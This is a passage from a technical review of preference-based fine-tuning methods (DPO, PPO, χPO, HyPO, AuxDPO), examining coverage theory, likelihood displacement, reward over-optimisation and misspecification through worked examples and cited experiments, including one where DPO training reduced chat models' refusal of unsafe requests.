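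Let $u$ be the share of the source's responses that a given response beats. For one random response, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Two responses both fall below a given $u$ with probability $u^2$, so the better of the two has density $2u$. Its chance of beating a further response from the source, and its KL divergence from the source, are

$$\int_0^1 u\cdot 2u\,du=\frac{2}{3},\qquad \int_0^1 2u\log(2u)\,du=\log 2-\frac{1}{2}\approx 0.19 \text{ nats}.$$

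More pairs let SFT estimate this target more accurately, but they don't change it. Since the density $2u$ is never more than 2, SFT can at most double a response's probability under the source. An excellent summary that the source writes once in a thousand attempts would appear at most twice in a thousand. The optimal policy for the KL-regularised objective doesn't have this limit. With $\beta$ at 0.1, one extra unit of reward multiplies a response's relative probability by about 22,000.

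Suppose the trained policy now replaces the original source. It generates two new responses to each prompt, the judge picks the better one, and SFT runs again. Each new response is already as good as the better of two original responses, so the new target is the best of four. This target beats the original source 4 times in 5, with a divergence of 0.64 nats from it. A third round gives the best of eight, which wins 8 times in 9, with a divergence of 1.20 nats. The judge and the loss are the same in every round, so the limit in the first round must come from the fixed source.

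The best of $n$ responses wins at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, and its KL divergence is at most $\log n-(n-1)/n$. Beirami and colleagues show that this KL bound, which many papers treat as exact, can be far above the true divergence when the source often produces the same responses. For example, if a source gives one good answer and one bad answer with equal probability, the best of two is good three quarters of the time, and its divergence is only 0.13 nats. The divergence stays below 0.70 nats however many responses are drawn.

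In real datasets, annotators sometimes pick the worse response, which lowers the ceiling. A developer can raise it without retraining by drawing more than two responses per prompt and keeping the best, although finding a one-in-a-thousand response usually takes hundreds of draws. The calculation explains why SFT levels off on pairs from a given source. Most importantly, though, the height of the ceiling depends on that source, which may not be the model being trained. Copying a much stronger source can improve a model for a long time, while copying an unsuitable one can make it worse, as happened with Olmo 3.

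### What the pairs leave open for DPO

DPO can multiply a response's probability by any factor, so it has no such ceiling. Its weakness is that the stored pairs may leave much of the policy undetermined. For example, a prompt might have three possible responses, of which annotators only ever compare A and B. The table gives the reference policy and two policies that DPO might produce.

| | Reference | Nearby policy | Distant policy |
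|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Probability of A | 0.5 | 0.833 | 0.05 |
| Probability of B | 0.4 | 0.067 | 0.004 |
| Probability of C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.946 |
| KL divergence from the reference, in nats | 0 | 0.31 | 1.99 |

The DPO loss depends only on how much the ratio of A's probability to B's has changed from the reference policy. That ratio is 1.25 in the reference and about 12.5 in both trained policies. The nearby and distant policies therefore have the same loss, even though one mostly writes A and the other almost always writes C. With $\beta$ at 0.1, both predict that annotators choose A over B about 56 per cent of the time. If that is the true rate, both fit the data perfectly, and another million comparisons of A with B would not distinguish the two policies.

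A KL penalty measured on the policy's own responses distinguishes the two policies. The distant policy writes C about 95 per cent of the time, and the log-ratio between policy and reference for C is 2.25 nats. At the same $\beta$, the penalty is 0.20 for the distant policy and 0.03 for the nearby one. Of all the policies with the same ratio of A to B, the one with the lowest KL gives C a probability of about 0.135, close to its starting probability.

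This penalty discourages large changes to the policy, but it does not depend on how good C is. If C is the best of the three responses, the developer wants the distant policy. PPO's reward model was not trained on any comparison that included C either, so its score for C is extrapolated from features C shares with other responses. If that score is 0.46 above A's, the distant policy is the exact optimum of PPO's objective at $\beta=0.1$. PPO is therefore safer than DPO here only if the reward model does not badly overrate C.

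Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, make the stronger claim that every policy PPO can reach by fitting a reward model to the pairs also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO can't reach every policy that minimises this loss. Their example is like the one above, except that the reference model gives the third response zero probability. PPO's optimal policy must also give it zero probability, because it multiplies the reference probability by a finite factor, but a policy that writes the third response 90 per cent of the time can still minimise the DPO loss.

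This proof depends on the reference giving some response zero probability. Swamy and colleagues show that DPO and PPO have the same optima regardless of coverage, provided that the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions and training finds the exact optimum. The two results are compatible. When the reference gives every response some probability, as a language model does, any DPO solution is also the PPO solution for some reward model that fits the pairs equally well. For the distant policy, that reward model overrates C by 0.46. The remaining question is which errors each kind of training tends to make in practice.

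The DPO loss doesn't favour the distant policy. If each response had its own adjustable score, and plain gradient descent raised A's and lowered B's by equal amounts, C's probability would fall to about 0.055 by the time the ratio reached 12.5. In a language model, all three responses share parameters, so an update on A and B also moves C, and the comparisons don't control the direction. Xu and colleagues tested this on small neural networks with eight prompts and eight possible responses to each. DPO raised the probability of one response missing from the preference data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated missing responses, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

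*Ultra-DPO* (2026) reports a similar pattern on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dialogue dataset. As DPO training continued, the policy kept getting better at predicting preferences on held-out pairs, but the win rate of its own responses against the reference policy's peaked and then fell. With GRPO and a learned reward, the reward score and the win rate rose together over the range tested. The curves follow one training run, though, so they don't show how the peak would change with more pairs.

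### The coverage theorems

A more general treatment comes from Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*. They assume that the reference policy wrote the stored responses, and they define two levels of coverage. Global coverage means that a single constant bounds the probability ratio for every possible policy:

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\text{glo}}\quad\text{for all } \pi, x, y.$$

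Global coverage requires that no policy give a response more than $C_{\text{glo}}$ times the probability the reference gives it. Since a policy may put all its probability on one response, the reference must give every response a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$. Local coverage requires such a bound, $C_{\text{loc}}$, only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference.

They prove that DPO has no performance guarantee without global coverage, even if its implicit reward is accurate on the reference policy's responses. In the proof, the reference policy generates only the first two of three possible responses, and DPO's implicit reward is slightly too low for both. Suppose it is too low by 0.01. With $\beta$ at 0.1, that is 0.1 nats of log-probability, so each response has only about 90 per cent of the probability it should have. Probabilities must sum to one, so the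 missing 10 per cent goes to the third response. The reference policy never generates that response, so the KL divergence is infinite and the objective is minus infinity. IPO fails in the same way.

With global coverage, DPO has a guarantee. If $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference's responses, DPO falls short of the best achievable objective by at most a multiple of $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The corresponding bound for an online method such as PPO is a multiple of $C_{\text{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which is never larger, because online training controls the KL divergence directly. If the learned reward always lies between $-R'$ and $R'$, moving away from the reference can gain at most $2R'$ in reward, so the optimal policy has a KL of at most $2R'/\beta$. Only policies within that limit need coverage.

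These bounds show which guarantee is stronger, but they can't be used to predict the size of any real gap. A language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability, so the penalty is never actually infinite. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{249}$ 53-token summaries, and some of them must have a reference probability below $10^{-249}$, so global coverage cannot hold with a useful constant. The local constant may also be enormous. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\beta$ at 0.1, the KL limit is 20 nats, and Song and colleagues point out that a policy with bounded KL can still have exponentially large probability ratios.

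The comparison also favours PPO by assuming that its reward scores are bounded. If a reward model could give the unseen response an unlimited score, PPO would fail on the same example. Song's team justify the assumption by noting that developers routinely clip or normalise reward scores, and say that no equally natural limit exists for DPO's log-ratios. This describes common practice fairly, but a developer could clip DPO's implicit reward too.

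A later survey, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), presents this result as a benefit of exploration, because online methods generate their own data and can discover high-reward responses that the dataset lacks. The original proof does not involve such discovery. It uses the new samples to keep the policy close to the reference, not to train the reward model. The online method in the theorem cannot generate any response that the reference never generates.

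A related bound suggests that poor coverage makes learning slow instead of stopping it. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, consider any method that learns only from pairs written by the starting policy. In the worst case, its error in estimating the ideal policy's parameters is at least proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}},$$

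where $n$ is the number of pairs and $C$ measures how poorly the starting policy covers the ideal one. Quadrupling the pairs halves this lower limit, and coverage that is ten times worse requires ten times as many pairs for the same limit. A developer could easily mistake such slow progress for a plateau, but the error has no fixed floor. The bound also applies to PPO with a reward model trained once on the old pairs, since all of its preference information comes from the same source. It separates old labels from labels on new responses, where each batch comes from a better policy and so covers the ideal one better. It does not separate DPO from PPO.

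### Learning about responses that are absent

The strongest version of the coverage argument also overlooks generalisation. A dataset can be informative about a response it doesn't contain, if that response resembles others that it does. Song and colleagues illustrate this with three responses described by two features. The first response has only one of the features, the third has only the other, and the second has half of each. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, and comparisons show that the second response beats the first by 4.5, then the third must beat the second by another 4.5. A policy built on the same features can work this out from comparisons of the first two alone. (The paper prints the weights in the opposite order, which would make the unseen response the worst of the three, but its argument requires it to be the best.)

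They then ran a simulation with 100 responses, 16 shared features and 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses. The best response was among the other 50. DPO and an online method both raised its probability, while the average log-probability of the preferred responses in the data fell. In a second simulation, they removed the shared features and used 500 responses, half of which appeared in the data. DPO raised the average probability of the unseen half, but it had no information about which of those responses were good.

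Language models fall between these cases. Comparing summaries that include the main point with summaries that omit it should teach a model something about summaries it has never seen, but is unlikely to teach it a style or problem-solving method that appears in none of the comparisons. Checking which exact responses are in a dataset is therefore a poor way to judge its coverage, and the kind of coverage that matters is hard to measure.

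### Keeping DPO close to the reference

If DPO's main weakness is that it does not check the responses its policy generates during training, a developer could fix it without training a reward model. Song and colleagues propose hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which adds a KL penalty measured on new samples. At each step, HyPO computes the usual DPO loss on a batch of stored pairs. The policy also generates a response to each prompt, and HyPO compares that response's log-probability under the policy and the reference model to estimate how far the policy has moved. The new responses do not need to be labelled or scored.

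On Reddit summaries, HyPO raised the GPT-4 win rate from 42.2 to 46.4 per cent for a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, and from 44.4 to 50.5 per cent for a 2.8-billion-parameter one. KL divergence fell from 45 to 27 nats for the smaller model and from 69 to 49 for the larger. Each figure is an average over three runs. The smaller model's gain is less certain, since its win rates varied by about 2.5 points between runs. HyPO also helped in training the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct on chat data. DPO lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, from 8.10 to 7.75, while with HyPO it was 8.09.

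An offline method can also be more cautious about responses that the data cover badly. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, ask whether over-optimisation comes from missing information or from an algorithm that makes poor use of the information it has. They conclude that the algorithm is partly responsible, and change one line of DPO. Let $z$ be the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference. DPO's implicit reward is $\beta\log z$. Chi-squared preference optimisation, or χPO, uses

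$$\beta\,(z+\log z).$$

With the extra $z$, a large increase in a response's probability requires a much larger increase in its implicit reward. At $\beta=0.1$, raising the implicit reward by 1 makes a response about 22,000 times as likely under DPO, but only about 9 times as likely under χPO. In the example with responses A, B and C, DPO reaches the distant policy if its implicit reward for C is 0.46 higher than for A, while χPO would need a difference of 1.39. A small mistake about an unseen response therefore does much less damage under χPO.

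The name comes from the chi-squared divergence, which the extra term adds to the KL penalty. This divergence grows with the average of $z$ over the policy's own responses. The average also measures coverage, and is 1.5 for the nearby policy and 9.0 for the distant one. Huang and colleagues show that a reward learned on the reference's responses becomes less reliable on another policy's responses roughly in proportion to the square root of this average. Penalising the average therefore makes the policy avoid responses where its reward estimate is likely to be wrong.

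From this they prove that χPO can perform nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. The gap in performance shrinks as $\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}/n}$, where $C^{\pi^*}$ is the coverage of that one policy. The known guarantees for DPO instead depend on the worst-covered policy it could have produced. The χPO proof assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, and they show that no method can have this kind of guarantee for general preferences.

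Their main example has a safe response with a reward of 0.5, which the reference writes half the time, and two rare responses, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. The rare responses each have probability $1/(2n)$, so $n$ pairs may well contain neither, and the learner may mix up their rewards. For $n=10$ and $\beta=0.1$, their formulas imply that a DPO policy that makes this mistake writes the zero-reward response 94 per cent of the time and the safe one 6 per cent. A χPO policy that makes the same mistake writes the zero-reward response 26 per cent of the time and the safe one 72 per cent. A larger $\beta$ makes DPO more cautious, but also prevents it from moving far enough towards truly better responses. In a more elaborate version, no value of $\beta$ solves both problems.

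Experiments on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model gave these win rates, in per cent:

| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | DPO | χPO |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8 | 56.5 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3 | 56.1 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0 | 48.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7 | 50.6 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4 | 52.8 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5 | 51.6 |

χPO prevents most of the damage from long training and weak regularisation. At the usual setting, with one pass and $\beta$ at 0.05, it is no better than DPO within the margin of error. So a developer who has already tuned DPO well should expect little from it, and the table gives no sign that over-optimisation was holding the well-tuned DPO run back. The experiment repeats the same pairs instead of adding new ones, so it can't show whether χPO would keep improving for longer as a dataset grows.

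*Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (2025) proposes a later remedy with offline and online versions. According to the paper, online data improve coverage, but the developer has to pay for new preferences during training. χPO can find the best policy that the data support but, like the other offline methods here, it cannot find one that depends on kinds of response the data give no information about.

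### The gap that remains

A KL penalty on new samples narrows the gap between DPO and online training but doesn't close it, so drift away from the reference doesn't explain the whole difference. Song and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO's win rates on Reddit summaries are still below published results for PPO. They suggest that a separately trained reward model may generalise better than DPO's implicit reward.

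Swamy and colleagues also make this objection and add three more. First, SimPO, an offline method with no explicit penalty for moving away from the reference, does well on several benchmarks. This is weak evidence, since a low learning rate could keep SimPO close to its starting point anyway. Second, online methods also do better on tasks where staying near the reference isn't particularly useful. The third and most persuasive objection is that online DPO kept its lead over offline DPO in their experiments even though both had the same regularisation.

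That result counts against KL control as the full explanation, but it doesn't rule out coverage in a broader sense, because the two methods trained on different responses. Coverage would also explain why online DPO, starting from the SFT policy, had almost no lead when the SFT policy had written the stored pairs. However, Tang's team found that offline training on a shuffled copy of the responses from an online run still did worse than the online run.

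Swamy's team also object that a policy's own samples add no information, but coverage theory doesn't depend on their adding any. HyPO could compute the reference model's probability for any response from the start, and sampling only determines which responses it checks.

Experiments by Xu and colleagues (2024) show that training on new responses can close much of the gap between DPO and PPO, but not all of it. The experiments used Llama 2 and Code Llama, which are long out of date, so the differences between methods matter more than the scores. On the HH-RLHF dialogues, a separate reward model not used in training gave the SFT model an average score of 0.532, DPO 0.611 and PPO 0.718. An iterative version of DPO, which trains on the model's own responses with labels from a learned reward model, scored 0.678. This closed a little over 60 per cent of the gap without any new human labels.

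Their safety experiment used SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. The starting model was trained on a different dataset, Alpaca, so its answers were unlike those in SafeRLHF. After DPO, only 55.4 per cent of its answers were safe. Fine-tuning it on the dataset's safe responses before DPO raised this to 71.8 per cent, which suggests that the mismatch was part of the problem. Iterative DPO reached 99.7 per cent after two rounds, about the same as PPO's 99.5. But removing pairs in which both responses were safe or both unsafe raised the rate to 95.8 per cent without any new responses. New responses also didn't close the gap in helpfulness, where iterative DPO stayed at about −3, measured against the dataset's official model, while PPO scored 1.7.

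The programming results are the hardest to explain by coverage. On CodeContest, a set of competition problems, the SFT model solved 15.2 per cent of test problems when it could generate 1,000 programs for each and submit ten. PPO raised this to 22.4 per cent. DPO on stored correct and incorrect programs reduced it to zero, and the model wrote many meaningless fragments of code, as one might expect if training had moved probability to responses outside the data. Iterative DPO solved only 3.2 per cent, although it should have avoided this problem because it trained on the model's own programs, which test cases labelled almost perfectly. On APPS, another programming benchmark, iterative DPO also did worse than the SFT model at all three model sizes, though the difference was small at 13 billion parameters.

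PPO did better in these comparisons when it could move further from its starting point, so its advantage did not come simply from staying close to the reference policy. With a basic configuration, it solved only 18.0 per cent of the introductory APPS problems, against 38.6 per cent for the SFT model. Normalising the reward signal and using much larger batches raised PPO's score to 42.3 per cent. Letting the reference policy gradually follow the trained one, which loosens the limit on how far the trained policy can move, raised it to 44.4 per cent. Fresh responses with reliable labels were not enough to make DPO work on these tasks.

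## The view that the DPO loss is at fault

The DPO loss measures how well the policy's implicit rewards predict which of two stored responses an annotator preferred, but users care about the responses that the model writes itself. Extra preference pairs could therefore keep improving the predictions while the model's writing stays the same or gets worse. This could happen even when the stored responses include excellent ones, so this explanation is different from poor coverage.

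On this view, the DPO loss is at fault because it can fall while both the preferred and rejected responses become less likely, provided the gap between them widens. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that accurately predicting which response is preferred therefore doesn't show that the model's own responses have improved.

### What one update does

Write $m$ for the margin, $s_\theta(y_w)-s_\theta(y_l)$, so that the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$. The derivative of this with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference policy's log-probabilities are constants, so the chain rule gives

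$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

The reference policy affects only the weight in front of the bracket. Call the two gradients inside it $g_w$ and $g_l$. A small step that lowers the loss changes the log-probabilities by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w)= c\,\big(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\!\cdot g_l\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l)= c\,\big(g_w\!\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2\big),$$

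where $c$ is the learning rate times $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. Subtracting the second from the first shows that the gap grows by $c\,\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, which is never negative. The chosen response has no such protection. It becomes less likely whenever $g_w\cdot g_l$ is greater than $\|g_w\|^2$. For example, if $g_w=(1,0)$ and $g_l=(2,1)$, the chosen response's log-probability falls by $c$ and the rejected one's by $3c$. The gap has widened by $2c$, so the loss has improved. An SFT step on the same pair would have raised the chosen response's log-probability.

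At a margin of 3, the weight $\sigma(-m)$ falls to 0.047, less than a tenth of its initial value. A new pair that closely resembles earlier ones may start with a wide margin and barely change the policy, which could look like a plateau. But the reward-model loss has the same factor, so such a pair may also barely change PPO's reward model.

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, argue that DPO's gradient is unbalanced in a way that a reward model's is not. They differentiate the loss with respect to the two probabilities, $\pi^+$ for the chosen response and $\pi^-$ for the rejected one, and find that the gradients have the ratio

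$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi^-}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi^+}=-\frac{\pi^+}{\pi^-}.$$

If the chosen response is ten times as probable as the rejected one, the DPO loss has a gradient ten times as large on the rejected response's probability, $\pi^-$, as on the chosen response's, $\pi^+$. As $\pi^-$ approaches zero, its gradient grows without limit and the gradient on $\pi^+$ vanishes. Yan and colleagues conclude that DPO gradually stops improving chosen responses and only suppresses rejected ones. A reward model's gradients on its two scores, by contrast, are always equal in size.

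Most of this imbalance comes from taking gradients with respect to probabilities instead of log-probabilities. DPO's gradients with respect to the two log-probabilities also have the same size, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, and log-probabilities are the natural counterpart of reward scores. The appendix to *3D-Properties* itself finds that the gradients for individual tokens are on the same scale.

DPO differs from a reward model, though, because any probability it takes from the rejected response has to go to other outputs. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes cases in which both stored responses become less likely while probability concentrates on outputs the model was already confident about.

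### Where the probability goes

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of chosen responses during successful training. They consider it harmless when the probability moves to equally good responses and harmful when it moves to much worse ones.

Their simplest experiment used a single prompt, a statement that the model had to agree or disagree with in one word. After SFT on the preferred word, they used DPO to train the model to prefer that word to another. In OLMo-1B, training to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. The preferred word's probability fell by at least 0.21 in every run. With a single prompt and one-word answers, neither conflicting pairs nor long responses can explain the effect.

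In their explanation, a language model represents the text so far as a vector, the hidden embedding, and scores each possible next token by the inner product of this vector with the token's own vector. A DPO update moves the hidden embedding towards the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. The vectors for "No" and "Never" probably share a large component that represents negation. The subtraction cancels much of this component, and what remains may be closer to the vector for "Yes" than to the one for "No".

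In longer responses, the hidden embeddings matter too. Razin and colleagues add up the hidden embeddings over all the tokens of each response, call the sums $H_w$ and $H_l$, and define the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

$$\text{CHES}=H_w\!\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2.$$

This has the same form as the condition for the chosen response's log-probability to fall, with hidden embeddings in place of gradients. To test the score, they trained models on sets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-judged responses, and varied the CHES scores between sets. The chosen responses' log-probabilities fell more in sets with higher scores, and rose in the lowest-scoring sets. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the fall.

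Displacement made two chat models refuse fewer unsafe requests after DPO training meant only to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and a judge preferred refusals to answers. In more than 70 per cent of the pairs both responses were refusals, so a separate reward model ranked them. After DPO on these pairs, Gemma 2B's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent, and Llama 3 8B's from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent.

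Keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rates instead. Keeping up to 15 per cent gave similar results, but keeping more made the rates fall again. In this case, adding preference pairs made DPO models worse because of how the loss handles similar responses. The case is unusual, however, because most of the pairs expressed hardly any preference. The results also count against the idea that a model's own responses always make safer training data, because the harmful pairs came from the models themselves, while DPO on responses from a varied set of other models caused no displacement.

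*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still calls displacement a critical issue and links it to pairs with weak or ambiguous preferences. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tries to prevent it by changing the penalty that keeps the policy near the reference. But Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, so displacement may usually be harmless there.

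### When a falling probability does no harm

Chosen responses often have to become less likely if the model is to change at all. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* explains why. Developers usually run SFT on the chosen responses before DPO, which makes those responses roughly typical of the reference policy. Over responses drawn from the reference policy, the average change in log-probability is

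$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

This average is zero before training and negative after any change to the policy. A policy that moves towards responses better than the usual chosen ones will make the usual ones less likely. In the paper's experiments on Reddit summaries, win rates rose at first as the average fell, and declined only once it had fallen a long way.

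In a useful check, Yan and colleagues trained Baichuan2-33B on mathematics problems with four sets of preference pairs. The sets differed in whether the chosen and rejected responses came from the model itself or from elsewhere. The outside chosen responses were the dataset's own solutions, and the outside rejected responses were a weaker Qwen model's answers. The last two columns give the percentage of answers that received full marks from GPT-4 on the MATH and SuperCLUE-Math tests.

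| Chosen responses | Rejected responses | Change in chosen, nats per token | Change in rejected, nats per token | MATH | SuperCLUE-Math |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before DPO | | | | 25.7 | 79.5 |
| Own | Own | −0.003 | −0.004 | 29.9 | 80.2 |
| Dataset | Own | +0.158 | −0.073 | 29.2 | 72.2 |
| Own | Qwen | +0.002 | −0.313 | 28.2 | 74.8 |
| Dataset | Qwen | +0.057 | −0.078 | 28.6 | 80.2 |

The chosen responses became less likely only when the model had written both responses in each pair, and training on those pairs gave the highest MATH score and tied for the highest SuperCLUE-Math score. Using the dataset's solutions as chosen responses and the model's own answers as rejected ones raised the probability of the chosen responses most, but lowered the SuperCLUE-Math score by more than seven points. The probability of the chosen responses followed the same pattern in a 13-billion-parameter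 model from the same family, where the MATH score improved only with pairs in which a Baichuan model had written both responses.

A rise or fall in the chosen response's likelihood is therefore a poor guide to whether DPO is working. Yan and colleagues put more weight on the likelihood of the rejected responses, which fell least in the best run. The table supports this only loosely, because the second and fourth runs had about the same drop but SuperCLUE-Math scores eight points apart.

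### Over-optimisation during the first pass

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the clearest evidence that a lower DPO loss does not always mean better writing. It reports training Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries with DPO, IPO and SLiC, using seven values of $\beta$ for each loss. The SLiC loss falls to zero once the margin reaches a fixed target. GPT-4 judged the summaries.

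Many of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs that could move far from the reference policy did best after a quarter of the data, then got worse as KL divergence increased. The decline happened within a single pass through the data, so repeated pairs can't explain it. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately. IPO was less prone to the problem, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no sign of it.

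For DPO and SLiC, a model's accuracy at predicting preferences had little or no relation to its win rate, and the loss predicted win rate no better. For IPO, accuracy and win rate were weakly related, but only because larger models did better on both. We would expect these results if training on more pairs made DPO models better at classifying responses but not at writing them. *Ultra-DPO* has since reported a similar split between classification and writing on dialogue.

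Length was part of the problem. Implicit rewards followed response length more closely in smaller models and in models under a tighter KL limit. If annotators tend to prefer longer summaries, a model can predict many of their choices from length alone, then write summaries that are too long. Correcting the loss for length changed the curves but did not remove over-optimisation.

These results are weaker evidence about dataset size than they first appear because, as in the Olmo 3 experiments, the decline may come from the number of updates rather than from anything in the later pairs. Over-optimisation can explain why a particular DPO run stops improving, but it doesn't show that DPO's loss is worse than training against a learned reward, because PPO over-optimises too.

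### An error that more data cannot remove

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) describes a fault in DPO that would remain even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. A statistical model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters can reproduce the process that generated the data. DPO's derivation assumes that the policy can assign any probability to each response, but a real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses.

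With unlimited comparisons, Gopalan and colleagues show, DPO minimises

$$\sum_{a,a'} n_{a,a'}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(a\succ a')\,\big\|\,p_\theta(a\succ a')\big),$$

where $n_{a,a'}$ is the number of times the dataset compares responses $a$ and $a'$, $p^*$ is the true preference probability and $p_\theta$ is the one that the policy implies. If the policy can match every preference, each term is zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise, DPO fits the most frequent comparisons best at the expense of the others.

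Their example has one prompt and three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so making A more likely makes B less likely. With $\beta$ at 1, the differences in DPO's implicit reward are $\theta$ for A minus C, $2\theta$ for A minus B and $-\theta$ for B minus C. The true differences are 1, −1 and 2, and no value of $\theta$ matches all three. The table gives the resulting policies.

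| | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Expected reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reference policy | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, almost all comparisons A against C | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each comparison | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| DPO, almost all comparisons A against B | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 1.20 |
| Best $\theta$ for PPO's objective | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 1.42 |

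When most comparisons are between A and C, DPO correctly learns that A is better than C. But it can raise the probability of A only by lowering that of B, the best response, and the policy ends up worse than the reference. A million more comparisons in the same proportions would lead to the same policy. A reward model with a separate score for each response could learn all three rewards, and PPO could then find the last policy in the table using the same single parameter.

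The reference policy covers all three responses equally well, so coverage alone doesn't guarantee a good result. This doesn't contradict the guarantee that Song and colleagues prove for DPO, because here the error in the learned reward never reaches zero.

Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix called AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable offset to each response's implicit reward. A constraint keeps the offsets from changing the direction in which PPO's objective would first move the policy. In the example, A and B must therefore have the same offset. If their offset is 1.5 higher than C's, the predicted differences become $\theta+1.5$ for A over C, $2\theta$ for A over B and $-\theta+1.5$ for B over C. Setting $\theta$ to −0.5 then matches all three true differences, whatever the counts.

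That gives the policy in the fourth row of the table, which is still worse than the best policy. The guarantee applies only when $\beta$ is large and the policy stays near the reference. At $\beta=10$, the repaired $\theta$ is within about 5 per cent of the best value.

In experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, the repair helped considerably. The starting model answered 25.4 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored 27.1 per cent with DPO and 39.3 with AuxDPO. When the training pairs came from MMLU-Pro itself, it scored 46.6 with DPO and 52.0 with AuxDPO. However, it is unclear how much of this gain comes from correcting misspecification. A large model has far more parameters than the dataset has responses, so satisfying the constraint exactly may force every offset to zero. The practical version only penalises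 violations within each batch, and also takes a step to keep the offsets from vanishing.

PPO's advantage in the example also depends on a reward model that can represent preferences the policy can't, but in practice the two networks are often copies of the same model. Yan and colleagues found that in a second pass over their MATH training pairs, DPO distinguished chosen from rejected responses perfectly, so a large policy can fit the comparisons it is trained on. It may still be unable to represent the right preferences across all prompts, but the AuxDPO experiments include no PPO run that could show whether this matters.

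Another proof, in *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025), shows that a broad family of losses, including DPO and IPO, cannot improve a policy on weak prompts without making it worse on prompts where the reference policy is already ideal. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 70 per cent of the time, and the reference policy and the ideal policy both write A at that rate. With $\beta$ at 0.1, DPO's optimum multiplies the odds of A by about 4,800, so the policy almost never writes B. This is a good reason to question the objective if variety matters. But PPO with an accurate reward has the same optimum, so the result can't explain why PPO does better than DPO.

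### Keeping the loss and changing the responses

If the loss were the main problem, DPO should do about equally well regardless of where the responses came from. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for how the responses affect the gradient. A gradient step raises a response's probability if the response won a larger share of its comparisons than the current policy predicts, and lowers it if the response won a smaller share. For example, a response that won seven of its ten comparisons becomes less likely if the policy predicted eight wins, which corrects an overestimate.

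The rule assumes that an update to one response doesn't affect others. Many preference datasets compare each chosen response only once, so it has won all its comparisons and, under the rule, its probability should rise. When Kim and colleagues took one gradient step on a single pair, the chosen response's probability did rise, and so did that of a similar response. When they took a step on a whole dataset, many chosen responses became less likely. They attribute this to interference between related responses, which is consistent with Razin's account that similarity causes displacement.

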